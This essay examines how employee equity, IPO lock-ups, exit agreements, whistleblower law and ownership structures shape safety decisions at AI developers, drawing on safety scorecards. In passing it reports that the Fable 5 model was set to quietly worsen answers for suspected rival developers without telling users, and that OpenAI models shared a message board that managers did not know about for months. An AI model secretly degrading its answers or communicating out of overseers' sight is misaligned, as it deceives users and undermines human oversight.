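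Anthropic has shown signs of more lasting change. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Moving people who would otherwise build new models costs more than a short delay, especially if they don't return to that work.

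Because of the co-founders' votes, outside shareholders could not have punished management for the delay, and they showed no wish to. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, adding roughly $250 billion to the company's value and about $3.5 billion to each co-founder's stake. This is some evidence that a company's share price does not always fall when it acts cautiously.

However, investors also had other news that day. Rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and the company published four cryptography papers the same day, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Shareholders may have bought because Anthropic's models looked more powerful than they had thought. They may also have expected the delay to cost very little.

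More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Amodei said no single incident had prompted the decision, but the delay made it easier for him to ask lawmakers to restrain the whole industry. He proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the wider plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

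In June, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argued that nobody could be relied on to stop Anthropic from building its next model. It said the strongest evidence against this view would be Anthropic delaying something important after it had listed its shares, and telling shareholders why. The November delay appears to meet that test. But management chose the delay and can end it, so it is better evidence that these managers are willing to slow down than that anyone could make them. What management does in January will be more informative if the safety work is unfinished and a rival has just released a better model.

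### Which decisions become public

These cases are not a representative sample. When a developer quietly holds back a model, there is little public evidence of the decision, because an unreleased model does not hurt anyone and may never have a name. Suppose a developer makes 15 important decisions, ten careful and five careless. If two of the careful decisions and four of the careless ones become public, outsiders will see a developer that was careful 33% of the time, when the true figure is 67%.

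The public record can also make a developer look more careful than it is. If the same developer announces all ten of its careful decisions and outsiders discover only one of its careless ones, 91% of its known decisions will be careful. Announcing restraint is also good publicity for a company whose business depends on being trusted. Some failures go unnoticed even by managers, as when OpenAI didn't know for months about the message board its models shared.

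Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He may be right, but to check, outsiders would need to know what the company had planned to release, when, and what it expected to earn. Company reports don't necessarily include this information. In its public benefit report, Anthropic (2026) counts more than 33,000 serious software flaws that defenders found with Claude. That result is valuable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gave up revenue, since a company interested only in profit would also sell its product to defenders.

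*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* makes the related argument that customers can see a refusal to arm the military and reward it with contracts, but can't see whether a developer trained a model more slowly than it could have. If this is right, commercial pressure will preserve the kinds of safety that attract attention and weaken the others. The contrast between Anthropic's military limits and its commitment to pause fits the argument, though two decisions are very little evidence.

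Disclosure can make up for part of this. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it published a 319-page account of the model's tests and safeguards. Within hours, researchers found a paragraph about a restriction that would make the model's answers worse, without telling the user, when someone appeared to be using it to develop a rival frontier system. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible but did not remove it. The researchers could object only because the company had disclosed the restriction. Developers publish far less about how they decide what to train and when to stop.

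## Equity and the conduct of AI company staff

Employees often know about a hidden restriction or a shortened test long before outsiders do. Many employees at the leading AI developers also hold so much stock that a modest fall in its price would cost them more than a year's salary.

### What staff hold and when they can sell it

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, when the company had roughly 4,000 staff. That is 34 times the typical figure at 18 other large technology companies before they went public, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by TechSpot. Stock-based pay was on course to equal 46% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 15% at Google before it went public.

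Competition for researchers pushed these sums up. In 2025 Meta tried to recruit senior AI researchers and executives with nine-figure pay packages, a few worth up to $1 billion. It hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. OpenAI responded with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions. It later dropped its six-month vesting cliff, so an engineer who is alarmed by what she finds in her second month can now leave with whatever has vested.

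Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held equity worth a combined $232 billion when the company listed in November 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) derives the figure from the prospectus. The calculation applies the listing price of $83 to options on 1.77 billion shares and to another 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares when they vest.

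The total comes to $43.9 million per employee, but this average is misleading. About $85 billion of the total is restricted stock units that staff had not yet earned, and staff would have to pay about $5 billion to exercise the options. Some of the options may belong to people who have left. But the total omits any shares that employees already owned outright.

The money is also very unevenly spread. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites outside estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 early ones held more than $100 million. If those estimates are roughly right, the typical employee held about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

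These options do little to encourage gambling, the usual worry about options, because their average purchase price is $2.91. If the shares fell from $83 to $41.50, the gain on an option at that price would drop from about $80 to about $39, so its holder would lose about as much as a shareholder.

Most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which could end early, after the first-quarter 2027 results, as Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, though they can sell some shares after about six months. As an exception, staff, former staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the listing price, and more can be sold in stages from 15 December. Even so,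 many employees who object to a launch this winter will have most of their wealth in stock they cannot sell.

Some Anthropic staff could sell shares before the company listed. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* describes a tender offer open to current and former staff with at least a year's service. The company later listed at more than four times that valuation. Ignoring dilution, an employee who sold $1 million of stock to become less dependent on Anthropic gave up more than $3 million in later gains. Colleagues who saw this may be slower to sell next time.

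### An evaluator with $4 million of stock

Suppose an evaluator, someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, holds $4 million of her employer's stock. She thinks a release should wait, but a delay would cut the share price by 10% and cost her $400,000. Releasing now has a probability p of causing an accident that makes the stock worthless, and a delay would prevent it. On money alone, she prefers the delay if

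4,000,000 × p > 400,000,

which means that p is above 10%. If she could sell half her stock at the full price between the release and the accident, she would have only $2 million left to lose, and she would prefer the delay only if p were above 20%. More generally, the threshold is

p > d / [L(1 − s)],

where d is the fall in price from a delay, L is the fall from an accident, and s is the fraction of her stock she can sell first. If the accident only halves the share price and she can sell half her stock beforehand, the threshold is 40%. If she can sell 90% beforehand, even a certain accident gives her no financial reason to wait.

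An employee who holds company stock loses the same amount of money in an accident that kills ten people as in one that kills ten thousand, if both wipe out the stock. An evaluator with a cash salary and no shares can recommend a delay over a 1% risk without losing money when the share price falls, though she may still worry about annoying her manager.

The assumed 10% fall may be too pessimistic. Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day it announced a delay in November 2026, although investors had other news to react to. If investors expect a delay to cost little, the conflict of interest nearly disappears.

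An evaluator also rarely decides alone. If her objection has a one in 20 chance of changing the outcome, it costs her $20,000 on average instead of $400,000. The expected benefit shrinks in the same proportion, so her threshold stays at 10%. But a quarrel with her manager is just as unpleasant whether or not it changes the outcome, and for junior staff it may well matter more than the stock. Equity should therefore influence behaviour most among the few people whose recommendation usually decides the outcome.

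This can happen without conscious greed. The Indian loan officers described earlier inflated their risk scores when they had a reason to approve loans, even though the scores did not affect their pay. Similarly, an evaluator who would estimate the risk at 12% if she held no stock might convince herself that it is 8% and recommend the release in good conscience.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

An ordinary shareholder who criticises a company loses money only if the criticism lowers the share price. Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, a departing employee who criticised the company could lose their whole stake, even if the criticism had no effect on the share price.

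In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Piper then published company documents that also gave OpenAI the power to exclude former employees from tender offers, which might have left them with no way to turn their equity into cash.

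Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put his equity at risk. The New York Times valued that equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. If his criticism had lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, an ordinary holding of that size would have lost $17,000, one-hundredth of what he stood to lose under the exit terms.

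After the Vox report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper's documents included company papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI promised not to cancel people's vested equity if they refused to sign, and released most former employees from their promises.

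OpenAI apparently never carried out the threat, but the threat could still have kept people from speaking. Nobody outside the company can tell how many kept quiet because of it, since the agreement forbade them to say so. Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

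In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop using financial threats to prevent criticism and to set up an anonymous way to report dangers. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, which suggests they still feared some penalty after the company had changed its policy.

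### What the law now protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Contracts cannot take that right away, so a developer could no longer use an exit agreement to prevent such a report.

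Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. This partly fills a gap at Anthropic, where the governing documents might not require managers to take a safety objection to the board. But a quarterly summary could easily reach directors after the launch it concerns.

The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a danger must rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report something illegal. The law also does not cover interviews with journalists. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill that would cover contractors as well as employees.

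Laws that can stop an employer from cancelling an employee's stock do not remove the conflict of interest that comes from owning it. An evaluator with $4 million of stock would still lose $400,000 if her report delayed a launch and the share price fell 10%.

### Paying evaluators in cash

Some people concerned about AI safety have proposed that developers pay risk evaluators entirely in cash. Evaluators would then have no financial reason to prefer a release, and the regulators and customers who rely on their findings would not suspect them of having one.

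OpenAI could afford to replace stock with cash if it did so only for evaluators. Replacing $1.5 million of stock per person each year would cost $150 million for 100 evaluators. Doing the same for all 4,000 staff would cost about $6 billion a year, a serious strain on a company that already loses money.

Recruitment is a harder problem. Staff who joined Anthropic in time to receive stock at the $350 billion valuation saw it rise severalfold within months. An evaluator paid the same amount in cash would have missed that gain and might see colleagues become far richer. Some good candidates would refuse the job. However, the people most willing to turn down stock may be less excited about the company's growth, which could be an advantage in an evaluator. Moving between evaluation and other research would also be awkward if each move switched a person's pay between cash and stock, so evaluators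 might become a separate group with less experience of building models.

Another objection is that paying evaluators in cash instead of stock would reduce their influence. When an evaluator with $4 million of stock says a model is too dangerous to release, colleagues know that she is arguing against her own financial interests. They may also see her as one of them. They may dismiss a warning more easily if the evaluator owns no stock, because she has no money at stake.

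This argument has some merit, but a warning that costs the evaluator money is useful only if she gives it. If she considered only money, the evaluator with stock would keep quiet about any risk below 10%. That includes a 3% chance of a disaster that harms millions of people, which would be an excellent reason to delay. A company that believes its evaluators only when they sacrifice money also has a bad process for dealing with risk. It would do better to decide in advance which test results will stop a release.

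Many evaluators already own AI stocks. This matters little if the shares are in an ordinary index fund. Someone with $500,000 in a fund that has 1% of its money in her employer would lose $500 if the employer's shares fell by 10%. It matters much more for a researcher who moves into evaluation with years of accumulated company stock. The company could require her to sell, as governments often require of officials, but she might have to wait for a lock-up to end. Shares in a rival cause the opposite bias. An evaluator who came to Anthropic from OpenAI with a large OpenAI stake might profit from delaying an Anthropic release.

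The biggest gap in the proposal is that the executives who read the evaluators' reports and make the decision would usually still hold stock, and the incentive matters most for them. One possible alternative for both groups is equity that pays out only if the company's AI turns out to be safe and beneficial. That would be a good incentive if people could agree on how to judge whether the AI met that standard. Another is a large prize for evaluators whose warnings prove correct. But a successful warning often prevents the event that would have proved it right, and only people with other income could afford to wait for the prize.

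### Pledges to give the money away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe" (ABC News, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

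A 10% fall in the share price would reduce the value of a founder's $20 billion stake by $2 billion. If the founders keep their pledge, $400 million of that loss would come out of the founder's own fortune and $1.6 billion out of future donations. The pledge therefore removes 80% of the financial incentive for a founder who doesn't care about the charities, but none of it for one who values a dollar given to charity as much as a dollar kept.

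A generous founder may want a high share price even more than a selfish one. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, then $1.6 billion could save 320,000 lives. A founder who reasoned this way could oppose a costly delay with a clear conscience, and might find this motive easier to defend to colleagues than a wish to be richer. But someone who counts the lives that donations would save should also count the lives that an accident would take, which a selfish founder would ignore. A pledge to donate may therefore improve founders' decisions if they estimate the danger correctly, but if they underestimate it, the pledge gives them another reason to go ahead.

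Anthropic's employees face a similar incentive. About half of them take part in its donation programme, in which the company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. If a longer-serving engineer pledges 1,000 shares, her chosen charities get 4,000, worth $332,000 at the listing price. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost the charities $33,200, compared with the $8,300 it would have cost her if she had kept her 1,000 shares.

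Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also gains from a higher share price. The board may give it another 2% of the company each time the price rises 50% over a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the listing price. The next gift could therefore come at $124.50 a share and would be worth around $42 billion. Staff who hope to see that money spent well have a reason to want the price to reach that level.

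The conflict ends only when someone sells the shares. A donor who gives stock to a charity that immediately sells it has no financial reason, selfish or generous, to care about the price of those shares. The lock-up delays this because many Anthropic staff cannot give away most of their shares before spring 2027 either.

### The letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is evidence that equity does not reliably keep staff quiet. The open letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on its release that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. By September there were more than 1,300, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, who had become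 chief scientist of Meta AI after leaving OpenAI. Many of the signatories had a fortune in AI stock but still said publicly that the industry might need to slow down.

But the signatories wanted the option of slowing every leading developer at once, rather than asking their own employers to stop. A shared delay should hurt any one company's share price less than a delay by that company alone. If it would cut the price by 3% instead of 10%, the evaluator's threshold drops from 10% to 3%. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His comment is consistent with the signatories fearing the technology and also having a lot to lose if their own companies fall behind.

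Signing also took little courage at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. The letter is good evidence that stock does not prevent people from seeing the danger or talking about it, but weak evidence of what they would do in a meeting where their own company's launch was at stake. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter against their board in November 2023, when they had a share sale to lose.

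In September 2026, two senior Anthropic employees supported parts of the account given by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned publicly from the company, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10% and said the company was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, so comments like these could have cost him and his colleagues a great deal of money.

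Samuel Marks wrote that among AI company staff, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually hold the most stock, so if equity simply suppressed concern, they would be the least concerned. But they also know more about the models and have more standing to speak, which may explain the difference. Marks added that companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Equity may therefore have less effect on what people believe about the danger than on what they are willing to do about it.

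### Who speaks up and who leaves

Dissent should be easier for employees who have already turned some of their wealth into cash. Compare two evaluators who each hold $4 million of stock, one with $100,000 in savings and the other with $20 million. A $400,000 loss is about 10% of the first evaluator's wealth but less than 2% of the second's, and the second can also afford to be fired.

However, the employees with the most cash usually also have the most stock. An early Anthropic employee with $20 million in the bank and $100 million in shares would lose $10 million from the same delay, or about 8% of her wealth. She would still be rich, but she may be used to thinking of the money as hers, or have promised some of it to charity.

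The best-known dissenters acted before they were rich. Kokotajlo risked most of what he owned, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. Their cases show that some people will risk or give up a great deal of money to speak out. But two cases cannot show that money doesn't matter, because anyone whom money persuaded to stay quiet never made the news.

Large offers from rivals can also make staff more independent. A researcher whom Meta would hire immediately has much less reason to fear her manager at OpenAI. But she can use such an offer only by leaving, so a developer may lose the people most willing to object. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes how safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026.

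Even a moderate difference in departure rates can greatly reduce the share of employees who worry about safety. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are very worried about safety, and that each year 30% of them leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. After three years, leaving aside new hires, 34 worried employees and 656 others remain. The worried share has fallen from 10% to 5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Enforcement of safety norms would probably weaken by more than half, since someone who objects alone is easier to ignore than someone with a few allies.

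Whether such departures make the industry more dangerous depends on where the worried staff go. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and then wrote that safety culture there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, so another developer gained his expertise. Kokotajlo instead warned the public from outside the industry, where he could speak more freely but had no access to unreleased models.

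Unvested stock probably slows such departures, as it did among chief executives. At Anthropic, many employees will be able to sell most of their vested shares for the first time in spring 2027. Some will probably resign soon afterwards, but people who suddenly become rich leave ordinary companies too. The number of resignations will therefore be of little use as evidence unless safety staff leave at a noticeably different rate from everyone else.

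## Comparisons of AI developers with different owners

If structures that protect a mission make developers safer, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave better than Google DeepMind, Meta's AI unit and xAI, which belong to conventional companies. Three outside groups have graded all five on safety. Anthropic comes first on every scorecard, but OpenAI does not always score higher than Google DeepMind, which has neither a trust nor a charity overseeing it.

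### What the scorecards measure

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies from A to F on evidence available by 3 June. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

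SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only the safety policies that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI Lab Watch (2025), a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives the most weight in its scores to risk assessment and to preventing AI systems from secretly working against their developers.

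The table lists these scores alongside each developer's structure. The December index scores are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| Developer | Structure | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit control | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
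| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta's AI unit | Part of Meta, under its founder's control | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | Under Musk's control, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |

The other four companies in the July index are Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, all ordinary for-profit companies with scores below 0.9. If the ranking were random, OpenAI and Anthropic would take the top two of nine places one time in 36. On AI Lab Watch's list of seven companies they came first and third, and a random ranking would put both in the top three one time in seven.

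OpenAI and Anthropic average 2.47 in the July index, 1.54 higher than the other seven companies, which average 0.93. But the conventional companies also differ a great deal from one another, with Google DeepMind scoring 1.68 higher than Mistral.

The index also creates part of the correlation itself, because one of its four governance indicators is the company's legal structure. A company can therefore gain credit for a trust that has never done anything. The effect seems only moderate. With the letter grades converted to their usual numbers, leaving out governance reduces Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind from 0.60 to 0.46 and doesn't change the order of the five developers.

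In SaferAI's detailed ratings, Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35% on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The other three developers scored 11% to 16%. On risk analysis, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it would measure that risk, Anthropic scored 21%, OpenAI 28%, and the others 21% to 27%. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two with unusual structures, have clearer written rules about who decides, but their limits on the risk they will accept are hardly clearer than the others'.

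### Documents and conduct

Stelling and colleagues admit that a developer with good safety habits but few documents can score worse than one with poor habits and many documents. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in their ratings because its policy contains firmer commitments, although Meta is far behind on the other two scorecards. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the report developers usually publish on a model's tests, after committing to share its test results.

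The Future of Life Institute likewise relies mainly on public information and says its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside. The institute's index also gives developers credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A careful developer might reasonably decline to do either.

Developers with different owners differ less in how well they have kept to their missions than in their overall grades. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause when their models become too dangerous. All four also reversed bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's score fell by only 0.01 in the six months when it removed its promise to pause, so the overall grade is evidently not very sensitive to a broken commitment.

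The weakened pledges support Lévesque's view that these companies follow the market whatever their legal form, but Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is an exception.

The index's closest measure of norm enforcement is its score out of ten for the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Google's and Meta's scores depend partly on what they told the institute privately. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell short of their policies, and objected that Meta was enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. A company does not need a special ownership structure to have a decent written policy, and OpenAI's record suggests that such a structure does not guarantee good practice either.

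### Google DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google DeepMind is the most useful comparison because its founders wanted a protective structure and did not get one. Google bought the company in 2014. 9to5Google relays a report that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The founders later spent years negotiating for more independence and suggested, among other things, a legal structure like a nonprofit's. Google, which was paying for DeepMind's large losses, rejected the request in 2021.

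For a long time DeepMind kept some practical independence under its co-founder Demis Hassabis, but he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Several engineers worry that the barrier between DeepMind and its parent is breaking down (Fortune, *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this, and a spokesperson said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Koray Kavukcuoglu (Fortune, *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). If the engineers are right, DeepMind's independence depended more on Hassabis than on any agreement.

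Military work offers a more direct comparison with Anthropic. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes a deal that lets the US military use Google's models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. It argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that this would not happen. Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use of Claude. The contrast fits the view that ownership matters, but the managers' own beliefs are a simpler explanation, because Anthropic's trust did not yet have the board majority needed to force a refusal.

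Google DeepMind also gets its cash from its parent, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to raise theirs (Axios, *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, 2026). Having a conventional owner might make DeepMind less careful, while not having to raise money might make it more careful. These could offset each other, leaving its score close to OpenAI's even if both effects were large.

### Meta and xAI

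Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout the period covered by the scorecards, yet its grades changed. Meta failed the institute's first index in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum. By July 2026 it had a D+ and had overtaken xAI and Z.ai. Reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a leadership reshuffle. A change of managers can evidently matter even when the owner stays the same.

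OpenAI's grades show why such changes should not be overinterpreted. It received a D+ or lower in 2024, when its profits were capped, and a C+ in December 2025, two months after it removed the caps. This does not show that removing the caps made OpenAI safer. Its later drop from a C+ to a C also means little, since the underlying score fell by only 0.03.

xAI had a mission-protecting legal form for a while. According to the index, the company incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary business, and the next month it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. It dropped that status in May 2024, but still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later, before the change became public. SpaceX's purchase in February 2026 valued the company at about $250 billion.

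xAI's history is good evidence that benefit-corporation status protects a mission poorly when the people in control can quietly remove it. It is much weaker evidence about safety. SaferAI rated xAI the worst of the developers it assessed in October 2024, as Chow (2024) reported in TIME, but the company was only 19 months old. Its index score fell sharply after the sale to SpaceX, from 1.17 to 0.65. However, xAI had also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time, and reviewers criticised reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of minors. Musk was in charge before and after the sale, and the institute stopped collecting evidence nine days before SpaceX's listing, so the fall cannot show the effect of public shareholders.

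### How founders' beliefs could explain the scores

Founders who worry about AI may choose both a mission-protecting structure and strict safety policies. In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, half have worried founders. Of the worried founders, 80% choose a mission-protecting structure and 90% adopt strict policies, whatever structure they have. Of the others, 20% choose such a structure and 10% adopt strict policies.

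| | Mission-protecting structure | Conventional structure |
|---|---|---|
| Worried founders | 72 of 80 are strict (90%) | 18 of 20 are strict (90%) |
| Other founders | 2 of 20 are strict (10%) | 8 of 80 are strict (10%) |

Within each row, developers with a mission-protecting structure are just as likely to be strict as conventional ones. The overall difference, with 74% of the developers with the structure being strict compared with 26% of the conventional ones, therefore isn't strong evidence for the structure.

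A fair comparison would therefore need developers whose founders had similar beliefs. DeepMind's founders asked for nonprofit-like independence, so their beliefs were probably similar to those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders. Google DeepMind's July score is 0.27 below OpenAI's and 0.65 below Anthropic's, much less than the gap of 1.54 between the two groups of companies. This suggests that founders' beliefs explain a large part of the difference between the groups, but three developers are too few to establish it.

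It is also hard to know what founders really believe, and their statements are poor evidence of what they will give up for safety. Musk supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, when much of the industry opposed it. That would place him among the worried founders, but his company, xAI, received an F.

### A better test

Following one developer before and after a change of ownership would be more informative than comparing developers with different owners. Researchers would need dated records of the share of staff time and computing power that went to safety each month, the planned and actual date of every release, the reason for each delay, and how managers responded to safety concerns raised by staff. They should fix their definitions in advance, including what counts as safety work. Otherwise a developer could report more safety work just by relabelling ordinary security work.

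Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 offers one such date, and OpenAI, which is still private, offers a comparison. Suppose the share of staff concerns that led to a change of plan fell from 40% to 30% at Anthropic in the year after its listing, and from 40% to 36% at OpenAI. The estimated effect of the listing, in percentage points, would be

(30 − 40) − (36 − 40) = −6.

Release delays alone would probably not settle the matter, because there are too few releases. If delays have a standard deviation of three weeks, and a developer releases six models in the year before a listing and six in the year after, the standard error of the change in the average delay is

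3 × √(1/6 + 1/6) = 1.7 weeks.

Only a change of about three and a half weeks or more could be distinguished from chance. Staff concerns are probably more numerous, but detecting the six-point effect would still require about 1,000 a year at each company.

The records would have to go back well before November 2026, because a company may change its conduct while it prepares to list. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause nine months before its listing. Researchers should also look separately at spring 2027, when the staff lock-up ends. A change that began in November would suggest the influence of the new shareholders, while one that began in the spring would suggest the influence of employees' new wealth.

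Some of the necessary records should already exist, because the California law that requires anonymous reporting channels also makes developers send monthly updates to anyone who uses one. Anthropic should therefore have more than ten months of reports from before its listing. But outsiders can't yet see them, and none of the nine companies in the index gave the institute evidence of regularly measuring how such reports turn out.
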